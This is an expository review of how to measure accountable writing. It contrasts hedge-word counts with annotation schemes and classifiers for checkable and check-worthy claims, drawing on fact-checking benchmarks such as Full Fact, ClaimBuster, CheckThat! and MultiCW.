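# Specific and checkable claims as signs of accountable writing

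## Accountable writing and what hedge counts miss

Writing is accountable when its claims are definite and their origin is plain, so that others could show the author to be wrong. A claim here is any statement that presents something as true. A surveyor who reports a 40-centimetre crack in the north pier of a particular bridge writes accountably even if there is no crack, because anyone with a ladder and a tape measure can check. This idea is close to one from the philosopher of language Robert Brandom, who describes an assertion as a commitment that a speaker makes to others, who can then build on it in their own reasoning. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) uses Brandom's account to explain why overstatement is harmful. Readers draw further conclusions from the inflated claim, and nobody holds the author to account for those conclusions.

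Epistemic honesty means stating claims with exactly as much confidence as the evidence supports. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, distinguish it from accuracy. A lucky guesser who sounds certain is often right but still dishonest in this sense, and a careful forecaster can be honest but wrong. Understatement can also be a fault. In *The Polite Liar* (2025), DeVilling proposes dividing the confidence a text expresses by the support its evidence gives. A ratio far below 1 means the writer hedged despite strong evidence. DeVilling concedes that the ratio is an ideal to aim at and is hard to compute because evidential support is hard to measure.

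Writing can be accountable without being honest, and the reverse. A fraudster who publishes exact but false figures under a real name writes accountably but dishonestly. A friend who says "I have a bad feeling about that bridge" is honest but gives the listener nothing to check. Readers can judge accountability mostly from the text, but honesty depends on what the author knew, which readers seldom know.

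Scoring whole documents for specific, checkable claims can help someone judging news coverage find articles with statements that a reader could follow up. Auditors of company reports have a similar need. *Measuring climate credibility?* (2026) compares the amount of climate language in earnings calls, where managers present results to investors, with later changes in the companies' emissions. It does not assume that more climate talk means better environmental performance, partly because managers may just be discussing a risk that already worries investors. Treating the talk as a costly signal would require knowing what the company had committed to.

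Language models learn from far more text than people could read. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) used a small language model to score 322 million rows of web text for educational value in about 72 hours, and kept only material above the median on all three of its quality dimensions. The scores did not measure accountability, but the same process could use any scorer, and a bad one would discard the wrong documents on the same scale.

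### Counting hedges

The easiest way to score a text for accountability is hedge counting, which uses a word list or a classifier to find the number or share of hedges in the text. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "may", "probably" or "some say". The reasoning is fair enough, since an author who qualifies everything is hard to prove wrong. Four invented sentences show how well the method works.

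- (A) "The council's audit of 12 March 2024 found that 14 of 60 bridges needed repair."
- (B) "The audit suggests that 14 of the 60 bridges probably need repair before 2027."
- (C) "Our bridges are in a shocking state."
- (D) "Some experts say that a number of bridges may need attention."

If we count "suggests", "probably", "some" and "may" as hedges, A and C have none and B and D have two each. But a sceptic can check A and B by obtaining the audit and sending an engineer to the bridges, whereas C and D contain hardly anything to look up.

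Researchers still use word lists on a large scale. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, counted hedges per 10,000 words in 14,262 papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, using a fixed list of 57 words. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, subtracts words of certainty from hedges in each forecaster's written justification:

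Uncertainty = (G − C) / W × 1000

Here G is the number of hedging terms, C the number of certainty terms ("clearly", "inevitable") and W the number of words. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, built another list to study interviews with four public commentators. None of these lists finds a hedge in A or C. On B and D they disagree:

| Word list | Hedges in B | Hedges in D |
|---|---|---|
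| "suggests", "probably", "some", "may" | 2 | 2 |
| Kosch and colleagues | 2 | 1 |
| *Who Saw It Coming?* | 0 | 1 |
| Chen | 1 | 0 |

So whether B is more hedged than D depends on the list of hedge words. The inflation study's list includes "may" but not "probably", while Chen's includes "probably" but not "may".

A longer list of hedging terms does not fix this. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) merged two earlier collections into a list of 536 terms and had three reviewers judge each one. They found that 386 terms added uncertainty, 104 were neutral and 46, such as "definitely" and "always", added certainty, so more than a quarter of the supposed hedges did not hedge. Word counts also ignore context. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) treats its count of modal verbs as an upper bound on hedging because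 "may" can give permission and "could" can describe an ability. Kosch and colleagues acknowledge that hedges in quotations count the same as the authors' own.

Chen measured how much ignoring context can distort word counts, using words that express certainty rather than hedges. Word counts suggested that all four commentators sounded more certain in months when they were more negative, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.93 (1 would mean that the two rose and fell in perfect step). Two widely used published word lists gave the same pattern. When a language model classified the sentences instead, the link was no longer significant for any of the four. Of 547 sentences from one speaker that the word list had flagged as certain, the model classified 135 as hedged and 88 as neutral. In one flagged sentence, the list had counted words in the phrase "never absolutely totally confident" as signs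 of certainty. Chen had no human labels to check which method was right, but a second language model gave similar results on a sample, and the quoted examples are convincing.

### Classifiers

A classifier can learn from context whether a word is being used as a hedge, which a word list cannot do. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes the competition that produced the standard test. Two linguists marked hedging cues by hand in biomedical papers and Wikipedia paragraphs, and a chief annotator settled their disagreements. The linguists could leave a typical cue word unmarked where the context justified it. A sentence was labeled "uncertain" if it contained at least one marked cue. Twenty-three teams then built systems to reproduce the labels.

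In the Wikipedia part, the cues were "weasels", expressions that seem to say something important but are vague or unsourced. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2012) gives the example "It has been claimed that", which doesn't identify who made the claim, so nobody can verify the source. This objection is more about accountability than doubt. The weasel guidelines also cover boastful words such as "legendary" and "superior", so an annotator might have marked "shocking" in C. Under the biomedical guidelines, both A and C would count as factual.

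The organisers scored each system by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are uncertain, and recall is the share of uncertain sentences that the system flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either of them is low. The best system on Wikipedia had a precision of 72.0% and a recall of 51.7%, giving an F1 of 60.2, so it missed nearly half of the 2,234 uncertain sentences in the test. Another system had a precision of 94.2% but a recall of only 6.6%, for an F1 of 12.3. On biomedical papers the best F1 was 86.4. Farkas and colleagues suggest that hedging in biology follows fairly simple patterns, while weasel words are more varied.

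Progress on the Wikipedia data was slow. *You should probably read this* (Katerenchuk and Levitan, 2024) reports a previous best of 67.5 and reaches 70.2 with a small neural network. More recent work uses a large language model with written instructions. The rubric in *Jagged Judges* (2026) runs from 1, a direct argument with no caveats, to 5, a response so hedged that its position is hard to make out. Such a model can distinguish "may" as permission from "may" as a hedge. But it is still rating hedging, and even a perfect hedge detector would group B with D and A with C.

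### Marking down honest uncertainty

A conscientious engineer would write a sentence like B. The words "suggests" and "probably" show that the audit is evidence about the bridges' future condition, not proof. A scorer who treats hedges as faults marks the engineer down for using them.

Finer annotation does not help with B. The CoNLL-2010 annotators also marked the scope of each biomedical cue, the stretch of text that the hedge affects, so that software could set it aside and take facts from the rest. Under their rules, the scope of a verb runs from the verb to the end of its clause. In B that covers everything after "The audit", so the software would also set aside the number of bridges and the deadline.

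Some hedges are exact. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) labels "up to" as a hedge in "a grant of up to NIS 4,000" (new Israeli shekels), but a grant of 4,001 shekels would refute that claim. The scheme records the precision of quantities separately, though, so the exact figure is not lost.

Penalizing hedges would make more sense if hedged claims were more often wrong. The one direct test among recent studies, *MRI-Eval* (2026), found no such pattern, though it looked only at language models. It checked whether hedging predicted mistakes in 5,460 answers by four models to questions about magnetic resonance imaging. The AUC was about 0.50, meaning that a wrong answer was no more likely than a right one to be the more hedged of the two.

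People hedge for reasons that have little to do with evidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews findings that speakers hedge more when speaking to managers, teachers and parents, and that they hedge or strengthen a statement depending on how much accountability they are willing to accept. The same "may" can therefore come from honest doubt or from a wish to avoid blame.

Trends in hedge counts are ambiguous. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) cites a study by Yao and colleagues, who counted hedges in 2,652 articles in the journal *Science* and found that they became rarer between 1997 and 2021. They connected the fall with more promotional writing. They may be right, but the count would also fall if authors had stopped writing "may affect some patients" and started writing "affected 12 of 80 patients".

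### Passing confident vagueness

Counting hedges makes the opposite error with C, which gets the same clean score as A. C sounds confident, but no finding about any bridge would force its writer to retract it. Bakhshi quotes a longer example from a language model, a sentence listing six fields, from hiring to educational assessment, in which algorithms raise "profound, multi-dimensional, and deeply interconnected questions about equity". It contains no hedge, but without the adjectives its claim is that algorithms raise questions about equity, which few readers would have denied.

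Rewarding hedges instead of penalizing them doesn't solve the problem. The rubric in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) awards up to four points for hedging, on the grounds that it makes the other person less inclined to argue. Rewarding hedges is sensible in a conversation, but D would score well. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) instruct an automated auditor to look for contested topics on which more than 33% of a language model's answers contain no hedge at all, and to treat this as overconfidence. An answer with one stray "might" would count as hedged, while an answer reporting that three of five named trials found no effect would count as unhedged, although it describes the dispute exactly.

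Şenol and colleagues also give credit for hedging, with better reason. They asked language models 3,000 questions that the models should be unable to answer, about invented entities, events after the models' training and similar matters. A hedge is the right response to such questions. But a scorer given a news article or a web page cannot tell what grounds its author had.

Bakhshi tries to refine hedge counts by separating genuine markers of uncertainty, which tie a claim to some evidence, from "performed hesitancy", which only adopts the tone. In 225 argumentative texts, performed markers appeared about 0.11 times per sentence in language models' writing and 0.06 times in writing by both human experts and non-experts. These figures are provisional because a language model did the labelling and Bakhshi did not check it against human coders. The distinction is useful, but it is not a test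 of accountability. Bakhshi's example of a well-proportioned claim begins "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair", which is built very much like D. The claim may well be honest, but a reader who wanted to check it would still have to ask which studies it refers to.

### What a hedge count leaves out

A and B differ from C and D in several other ways. A and B are checkable, meaning that evidence open to others could in principle confirm or refute them. They are probably also check-worthy, meaning important enough to justify the effort of checking, unlike a claim about the colour of the audit's cover. Specificity is the amount and exactness of detail in a sentence, so "14 of 60" is more specific than "a number of". A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observations, and the more it rules out, the more falsifiable it is. A is more falsifiable than D because it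 excludes every count except 14, while D is compatible with almost any set of bridges. A also has a named source, meaning that the text attributes the claim to an identifiable person, organisation, document or dataset rather than to "some experts".

Hedges still matter. "Probably" gives B's author a way out that A's author lacks, though a numerical probability, which is also a hedge, would narrow it. A sensible document score would have to combine hedges with the other properties.

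Researchers can find hedges with a word list, but people have to judge these properties, and two people can judge the same sentence differently. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far independent annotators agree beyond chance. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Researchers usually treat labels with an alpha of at least 0.8 as reliable and draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8. The three reviewers of the clinical word list reached 0.72 on Fleiss' kappa, a closely related statistic, when judging listed terms, which should be easier than judging whole claims.

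When measures give scores rather than labels, researchers often use rank correlation, which compares the order in which two measures place the same items. It is 1 when the orders match, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated. In the bridge example, the simple count of hedges places sentences A and C tied below B and D, while checkability places C and D tied below A and B. The rank correlation between the two is 0.

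## Checkable claims

A claim is checkable if evidence open to others could in principle confirm or refute it. A checkable claim can still be false, and the surveyor's report of a crack in the pier was checkable even if there was no crack. An annotator can therefore judge whether a sentence is checkable without checking it, so measuring checkability takes much less work than measuring accuracy.

A checkable claim need not be important either. In *Towards Automated Factchecking*, Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018) left importance out of their definition because it depends on who is judging and changes with the news. They worked with Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, and noted that claims about the European Union became much more important in Britain after the 2016 referendum. The referendum did not make those claims easier or harder to check.

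### Full Fact's seven types

During the 2015 election campaign, Full Fact defined a claim as "an assertion about the world that can be checked", and encouraged its volunteers to ask a fact-checker when they were unsure. This definition became too vague as the collection of claims grew. An early set of guidelines distinguished trivial claims from explicit ones, but deciding which was which could be a political choice. One annotator might read "The NHS is there for everyone" as a platitude, and another as a claim about the law.

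In the final scheme, annotators put each sentence into one of seven types, which the researchers then convert into "claim" or "not a claim". Eighty volunteers applied the scheme to subtitles from British political television programmes. The shares below are for the 4,080 sentences on which a majority of annotators agreed.

| Type | Example | Share | Counted as a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity in the past or present | "1 in 4 wait longer than 6 weeks to be seen by a doctor" | 9.9% | Yes |
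| Prediction | School funding will have fallen by 5% by 2019 | 4.4% | Yes |
| Correlation or causation | "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility" | 2.6% | Yes |
| Law or rule | How many children one adult may look after | 1.9% | Yes |
| Personal experience | "I can't save for a deposit" | 3.0% | No |
| Other claim | "She just lost a parliamentary vote" | 23.3% | No |
| Not a claim | "What do you think?" | 54.8% | No |

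Three of the four types that count as claims have obvious public sources to check, namely official statistics for a quantity, studies for a cause and the text of the law for a rule. The fourth type, predictions, can't be checked until later, when the evidence is available. The guidelines exclude personal experience because people can rarely verify it with publicly available information.

Excluding the "other" claims is harder to justify, since they include claims about parliamentary votes, which are about as easy to check as anything a politician mentions. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues left this category out because annotators often confused it with "not a claim" and because Full Fact seldom wrote about such statements. Those are good reasons for a charity building a tool for its own staff. Someone measuring accountability would want to include claims about votes but leave out remarks like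 "It was a close call", which the scheme puts in the same category.

A question can imply a claim, so grammar is not a reliable guide to what counts as one. One volunteer asked about the rhetorical question of why unelected officials in Brussels should make rules against selling bananas in bunches of more than two or three. The researchers' answer was to label such questions by the claims they imply. This one implies that the rules exist, which anyone can look up.

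Agreement on the seven types was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46. Merging the types into two groups raised it. Alpha was 0.70, just enough for tentative conclusions, when the researchers counted only quantities as claims and set aside personal experience and predictions. It was 0.53 when they counted all four types, as in the table. They chose the wider grouping anyway because fact-checkers did not want to miss claims. The volunteers therefore agreed much more on whether a sentence gave a figure than on whether it made a claim that Full Fact could check.

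### Claims in parliament

*An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* extends Full Fact's types to 4,987 Hebrew sentences from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. It adds an eighth type, "irrealis mood", a grammatical term for wished-for or imagined situations. It also labels each claim separately, whereas Full Fact gave each sentence one label. For example, one speaker said that four subcommittees had been appointed and that "we" were supposed to submit recommendations by the end of January. The annotators labelled the first part as a quantity and the second as a rule.

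They then recorded details that a checker would need, such as who did what, when it happened, how exact the figures were and whether the speaker cited a source. They used the date of the session to work out what "yesterday" meant. They also marked sentences that leave out the person responsible, because speakers often do this to avoid commitment. The sentence about the subcommittees, for example, doesn't say who appointed them.

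The scheme's main label has three values: "worth checking", "not worth checking" and "not a factual proposition". These values do not separate claims that cannot be checked from claims that can be but do not need to be, because the researchers' instructions for language models put opinions and unverifiable claims under "not worth checking" along with obvious truths and unimportant claims. "The sun rises in the east" therefore gets the same label as a remark about the best dessert.

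Three linguists labelled the same 100 sentences to test agreement. The researchers dropped 35 sentences because the linguists disagreed about which claims they contained, so the results for the remaining 65 probably overstate the scheme's reliability.

| What the linguists labelled | Sentences on which all three agreed completely |
|---|---|
| Time expressions | 92.3% |
| Quantities | 67.7% |
| Main label | 56.9% |
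| Who acts, and words that introduce events or sources | 35.4% |
| Speaker's stance | 35.4% |

Every row except the main label combines several features, and a difference in any one of them counted as disagreement. The figure for time is probably high partly because some sentences mention no time. Still, the linguists agreed more easily on dates and numbers than on whether a claim was worth checking. Their kappa for the main label was 0.58.

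Software came close to that level only after training on the labelled sentences. On 56 sentences with one claim each, GPT-4, now an old model, matched the linguists' majority label 60.7% of the time when its instructions included examples. A smaller Hebrew model trained on the annotations reached 78.6%.

### Filling in the references

Nobody can check the claim "The policy cut it by half" without knowing which policy the author means, what it cut, where and over what period. Decontextualisation means rewriting a sentence so that it can be understood on its own. With invented details, this one might become "The parking charge that Northwick introduced in 2021 cut weekday traffic in the town centre by half between 2020 and 2022."

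A checker now knows which traffic counts to ask for. The rewriting also shows that the sentence makes two claims, one about how much traffic fell and one about why. The counts could confirm the size of the fall but not its cause, because drivers might have switched to a new bypass.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a language model to do this rewriting on answers by other models. It first looks for a verifiable proposition in the sentence, then fills in the references using only the original question and the two sentences on either side. Next it notes relations that the rewriting must preserve, such as cause or attribution, and splits the sentence into separate claims. If the surrounding text doesn't supply the missing references, the model marks the sentence as impossible to decontextualise. With so little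 context, the method could fail on a news article that named the policy only in its headline, even though a human reader would have no difficulty.

*How to Fact-Check Politics and the Media*, a guide from the American journalism institute Poynter, says that a fact-checkable statement must contain a fact or figure that someone can verify or put into context. It must also be possible to isolate the statement without losing context.

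Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, turned this requirement into a three-way test. They were cleaning up 14 collections of statements used to test fact-checking software, and had a language model read each statement without its source document and label it:

- **Verifiable:** the statement is self-contained and specific enough for a researcher to confirm or refute, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower.
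- **Ambiguous:** it sounds factual but lacks a crucial detail, such as which "growth factor" it describes.
- **Unverifiable:** it is an opinion, a fragment, purely hypothetical or too broad to measure, such as "Vanilla is the best flavor."

The model had to assign one of the last two labels when the right label was unclear. This removed about 42% of the statements, including "Employees have 52 days to accept" and "He supported moving cameras from current locations."

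Many of these sentences came from longer texts that may well have said who "he" was, so that figure does not mean that 42% of the original writing was vague. Even sentence A from the bridge example might fail the test, because it mentions "the council's audit" without naming the council, though readers of a local newspaper would know which council it was. A fair scorer should therefore use the whole document to work out what each sentence refers to, and mark the author down only if the document never makes it clear.

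A self-contained claim can still lack a clear verdict. Seo and colleagues found that 159 of the 1,749 statements in their final sample were ambiguous when compared with the source document. One was that the bookmaker Paddy Power had apologised for a tweet. In the document, a spokesperson said, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." The evidence is complete, but people can reasonably disagree about whether that is an apology.

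### Reported speech

A sentence that reports speech, such as "The minister said that the bridge is safe", involves two claims. The writer asserts that the minister said it, which a recording could confirm, but does not assert that the bridge is safe. Confirming that the minister said it does not establish whether the bridge is safe, so an annotator should record which of the two claims a label refers to.

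Full Fact's claim types do not distinguish between a claim and a report that someone made it. The example of a prediction in its guidelines attributes a forecast fall in school funding to the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute. Readers would have had to wait until 2019 to check the forecast, but they could have confirmed straight away that the institute had made it. A sentence reporting that the Brexit secretary "said he would guarantee free movement of bankers" was classed as "other" and so did not count as a claim.

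The parliamentary scheme handles reported speech better. It pairs each claim with the person who vouches for it and that person's degree of certainty. It also marks the words that introduce a source, such as "say" and "know". The choice of word matters because a writer who reports that the minister "knows" the bridge is unsafe also asserts that it is unsafe. A report of speech also needs an identifiable speaker, and "some experts say" doesn't provide one.

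### Private experience and secret data

To judge whether a personal claim is checkable, it makes more sense to ask whether it left evidence that others can reach than whether it begins with "I". Full Fact's guidelines treat "I woke up at 7am today" as uncheckable. A housemate or a phone might have evidence against it, but a stranger couldn't get that evidence. By contrast, when the Israeli minister Gilad Erdan reminded parliament that the fight against road accidents had been one of his main issues as an ordinary member, the annotators labelled the claim as personal experience but also as worth checking. That was sensible, since parliamentary records could show what he had worked on.

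An exact claim can still be uncheckable for ordinary readers if it rests on secret data. Suppose a company writes that its internal tests found 30% fewer errors. An auditor with access to the files could refute the claim, but an ordinary reader could not. According to *Methodology for the verification of public discourse*, staff at the Argentine fact-checking organisation Chequeado first ask the speaker for the original source of the data. If they cannot get direct access to it, they turn to documents, statistics and interviews.

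If the company refused to share its data and no other record existed, the public could not check the claim until someone released the files. An annotator who sees only the sentence cannot tell whether the company would share the data, and may well rate the claim too highly.

### Value words and vague terms

A claim can contain value words and still be checkable. "The bridge is dangerously overloaded" expresses a judgement, but an engineer can compare the traffic with the load the bridge was designed to carry. "Our bridges are in a shocking state" gives no comparable standard. The Journal FactCheck, an Irish fact-checking service, warns that seemingly checkable statements often turn out to be opinion or rhetorical flourish.

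Scientific writing has the same problem. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) asked two people with degrees in the relevant field to judge whether each of 958 claims from language models' answers about scientific topics was "scientifically check-worthy". Although the label refers to whether a claim is worth checking, the reasons given for rejecting claims were mostly vagueness and subjectivity, which affect whether a claim can be checked at all.

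The annotators agreed on 77% of the claims, but kappa was only 0.29. Chance agreement, calculated from those two figures, was about 68%, because one label was much more common than the other. Kappa was highest in the physical sciences and mathematics, at 0.43, and lowest in the arts and humanities, at 0.17.

Both annotators accepted "Micropores are less than 2 nanometers in size" and rejected a claim that a certain kind of image-recognition model leads to "more accurate representations", because it lacked a point of comparison. They disagreed about a claim that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" antibacterial coatings for medical implants, which has the same omission. Perhaps one of them assumed an obvious comparison, such as an uncoated implant.

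They also disagreed about whether migration caused by climate change "can create fertile ground for conflict". One annotator thought this too vague to check, while the other took "conflict" to mean any kind of social tension. In a third disagreement, one accepted a claim about the role of the Cynosarges, a gymnasium, in ancient Athenian athletics as a historical fact, while the other doubted that it was scientific. Better guidelines could settle the third disagreement fairly easily by specifying whether history counts as science. The first two are harder to settle because annotators would need a rule for how much missing detail a reader may supply.

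### How well people and software recognise checkable claims

People without special training recognise checkable claims only moderately well. In *Is That Even Checkable?* (2018), Merpert, Furman and colleagues gave 3,357 participants an extract from a fictional political speech and asked them which of its eight statements were checkable. On average, participants classified 69% of the statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

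A short training session improved performance significantly. Men, younger people, university graduates and people who analyse data at work tended to do better. Merpert and colleagues also found that political affiliation slightly reduced people's ability to judge statements by named politicians. This matters when recruiting annotators, because partisans may disagree about which claims are checkable as well as which are true. However, the test used only eight statements from one invented speech, and a different speech could well have been easier or harder.

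Some mistakes in identifying checkable claims come from not knowing who or what a sentence refers to. *ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) gives the example "Phineas and Ferb would have made the vaccine by now". A system that didn't know Phineas and Ferb are cartoon characters might take them for scientists, although "would have" is a strong hint that the sentence is hypothetical. In "I'm a nurse and Lindsey Graham got a vaccine before me", background information shows that Graham is a public figure whose vaccination might be on record.

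ContextClaim supplies such background automatically. It finds names in the sentence, searches Wikipedia for them and picks the most relevant extract for each. A language model condenses the extracts into a summary of about 150 words, and a classifier reads the summary and the sentence. Li and colleagues tested this on tweets about COVID-19 and on sentences from political speeches and debates. The table gives the F1 scores of four classifiers trained on each dataset to recognise checkable claims, without and with summaries by GPT-4o.

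| Classifier | Tweets, without | Tweets, with | Speeches, without | Speeches, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76.45 | 77.18 | 87.07 | 87.94 |
| RoBERTa | 78.53 | 78.64 | 89.42 | 89.71 |
| Llama 3 | 73.20 | 75.33 | 77.50 | 80.11 |
| Mistral | 74.37 | 78.19 | 88.05 | 85.43 |

Seven of the eight scores rose with context, but the three largest gains started from very weak results. A program that called everything checkable would score about 74.5 on the tweets, because 59% of the test tweets were checkable, and about 77.9 on the speeches. Llama 3 started below these scores on both datasets, and Mistral did on the tweets. Context added more than one point in those three cases. In the other five, where the classifier started above these scores, context added less than a point or, for Mistral on the speeches, took away 2.6.

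Gains were more consistent on the tweets across all configurations, including models given only instructions or a few examples. Li and colleagues connect this with names, because the system found something to look up in 91.9% of the tweets but only 37.6% of the political sentences. Even then, human raters gave GPT-4o's summaries of a sample of tweets 2.93 out of 3 for relevance but only 1.62 for usefulness in deciding whether a claim was checkable.

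Background information can also make an opinion look factual. With GPT-4o's summaries, Llama 3 missed 7 checkable tweets in the test set instead of 23, but it wrongly accepted 86 uncheckable ones instead of 71. Opinions and calls to action made up 27% of the false alarms that Li and colleagues examined in two of their systems. One of these tweets praised the president's "bold move" on vaccine mandates and said it would save "countless lives". A checker can use Wikipedia to confirm that there is a president and that there were mandates, but not to determine how many lives would count as "countless".

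## Check-worthy claims

Fact-checkers can't check every checkable claim. The 33 debates between US presidential candidates from 1960 to 2016 contained about 230 factual sentences each, going by the labels in Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020), *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*. In the 21 primary debates before the 2016 election, CNN checked about 11 claims per debate and the fact-checking site PolitiFact about 6. Hassan, Arslan and colleagues (2017) estimate in *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* that a typical claim takes about a day to research and write up.

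Fact-checkers therefore need a second filter, which picks out the check-worthy claims, those important enough to justify the effort.

### ClaimBuster

The first system to apply this filter automatically was ClaimBuster, which Hassan, Arslan and others began building in 2014. They had people sort sentences from presidential debates into three groups:

- **Non-factual:** "But I think it's time to talk about the future."
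- **Unimportant factual:** "Two days ago we ate lunch at a restaurant."
- **Check-worthy factual:** "He voted against the first Gulf War."

A factual sentence counted as check-worthy if "the general public" would want to know whether it was true. The coders therefore had to guess what the public would want to know. They classed "I was Governor of Georgia for four years" as unimportant, although it is exact and easy to look up.

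The researchers controlled quality by mixing in test sentences on which three experts had agreed. Coders gained 0.2 points for a correct answer, lost 2.5 for confusing a non-factual sentence with a check-worthy one, and lost 0.7 for any other mistake. The final dataset used only the labels of the 101 coders, out of 405, who had labelled at least 50 sentences and did not have a negative balance. Most of them were students.

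This selection makes the coders look more consistent than an ordinary group would be. Even so, they had trouble judging importance. Their most common mistake on the test sentences was to call an unimportant claim check-worthy. The researchers stopped collecting labels for a sentence once a majority of its coders, and at least two, had chosen the same label. The first two labels were enough for 64% of non-factual sentences and 52% of check-worthy ones, but for only 35% of unimportant claims.

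Hassan and colleagues then trained a classifier on 8,231 labelled sentences. It used the words in each sentence, their parts of speech and the types of names mentioned. The score it gave a new sentence x was the estimated probability that a coder would call it check-worthy:

score(x) = P(check-worthy | x)

When tested on sentences not used in training, the classifier had a precision of 72% and a recall of 67% for check-worthy claims, but only 43% and 24% for unimportant claims. One reason may be that unimportant claims made up just a tenth of the sentences, but importance is also hard to judge from wording. The two most useful features were past-tense verbs and numbers. Numbers appeared in 45% of check-worthy sentences and 6% of non-factual ones. These features help distinguish claims from opinions, but an unimportant claim can have both, as the sentence about lunch does.

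The classifier was better at ranking. Coders judged about 95 of its 100 highest-scoring debate sentences check-worthy. It did worse on a set of 1,000 political tweets, only 39 of which were check-worthy. Five of its ten highest-scoring tweets were check-worthy, as were 19 of its top hundred.

Hassan and colleagues also compared the scores with journalists' choices in the 2016 primary debates. Sentences that CNN had checked scored 0.433 on average and the rest 0.258, with almost the same gap for PolitiFact. The difference was statistically significant, but the average score for sentences that journalists chose was still below 0.5, the researchers' threshold for highly check-worthy claims. Social issues accounted for about 9% of the journalists' fact-checks but only about 2% of the sentences above that threshold. These results are dated, since the classifier predates large language models and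 later systems have done better on debate sentences.

### CheckThat!

Researchers can record which claims fact-checkers choose to check instead of guessing what the public wants to know. CheckThat!, an annual competition at the CLEF conference, took this approach when it began in 2018. Arslan and colleagues object that labels taken from a single organisation may reproduce its biases. *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019) reduces this problem by combining the choices of nine news and fact-checking organisations.

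Fact-checkers' choices also depend on what they have already covered. According to *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab on Automatic Identification and Verification* (2018), when a politician repeats a claim, fact-checkers comment on only one instance. If the labels were based on those comments alone, one instance would count as check-worthy and an identical one would not, so the organisers marked the repetitions in the debates by hand.

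Later editions moved from debates to social media and went back to asking annotators to judge check-worthiness. *Overview of CheckThat! 2020* (2020) calls check-worthiness subjective, and the organisers split the judgement into several questions so that annotators would consider different aspects. They also collected tweets by topic because a tweet's context affects whether it is worth checking.

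Check-worthiness was the only task to appear in every edition up to 2024, as *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab* (2024) notes. The 2025 and 2026 editions dropped it, so its latest results are from 2024. The table gives the best F1 score in each language, from Hasanain, Suwaileh and colleagues (2024), *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Check-Worthiness Estimation*. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the score a program would get by calling every text check-worthy.

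| Language | Test texts | Check-worthy | Best F1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 341 debate sentences | 26% | 80.2 | 41.0 |
| Dutch | 1,000 messages about climate change | 40% | 73.2 | 56.8 |
| Arabic | 610 tweets about the war in Gaza | 36% | 56.9 | 52.7 |

The English result is good, but the best Arabic system barely beat a program that flags everything, and five of the 13 Arabic teams did worse than that program. The winning Arabic team translated the tweets into English and classified them with a version of GPT-3.5 trained on English examples. *IAI Group at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that the team's score dropped sharply between the practice data and the final test, and suggests that the system had fitted its training data too closely.

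A change in the data probably explains much of the drop. About 75% of the Arabic practice tweets were check-worthy, compared with 36% in the final test, so the score for flagging every tweet would have fallen from 86.0 to 52.7. The organisers had also collected new tweets about a war that began in October 2023, and a classifier trained on tweets from the pandemic may not recognise which claims are worth checking in a war.

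The 2026 competition covers finding the sources of scientific claims, verifying claims about numbers and dates, and writing fact-checking articles. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, still describe judging check-worthiness as the first step in fact-checking. Whether a claim is worth checking depends on the claim itself, how many people are available to check it, and what else they could be checking.

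### MultiCW

The largest recent test, *MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026), is much broader than the competition's. It contains 123,722 texts in 16 languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Chinese and Slovak. About half of the texts are check-worthy, and about half are informal, such as social media posts. Another 27,761 texts in Italian, Macedonian, Burmese and Dutch test whether a classifier works in languages missing from the training data.

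Hyben and colleagues acknowledge that check-worthiness is a matter of degree, but they use a yes-or-no label. A claim qualifies if it matters to public welfare, is controversial, could influence opinion or behaviour, or comes from an influential source. It generally does not qualify if it is subjective, trivial or common knowledge, or has little impact. One of their examples of a low-impact claim is "The shop on 5th Street closes at 9 PM", which is easy to check and matters a good deal to anyone planning to shop there late.

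They finetuned three models, training them further on the dataset's labelled examples, and compared them with 15 larger models that received only written instructions. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Model | All texts | Informal | Formal | Four new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa, finetuned | 92.3% | 87.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |
| XLM-R, finetuned | 91.8% | 87.2% | 96.6% | 81.3% |
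| LESA, finetuned | 79% | 70% | 88% | 73% |
| Nemotron-4 340B, best prompted model | 79% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

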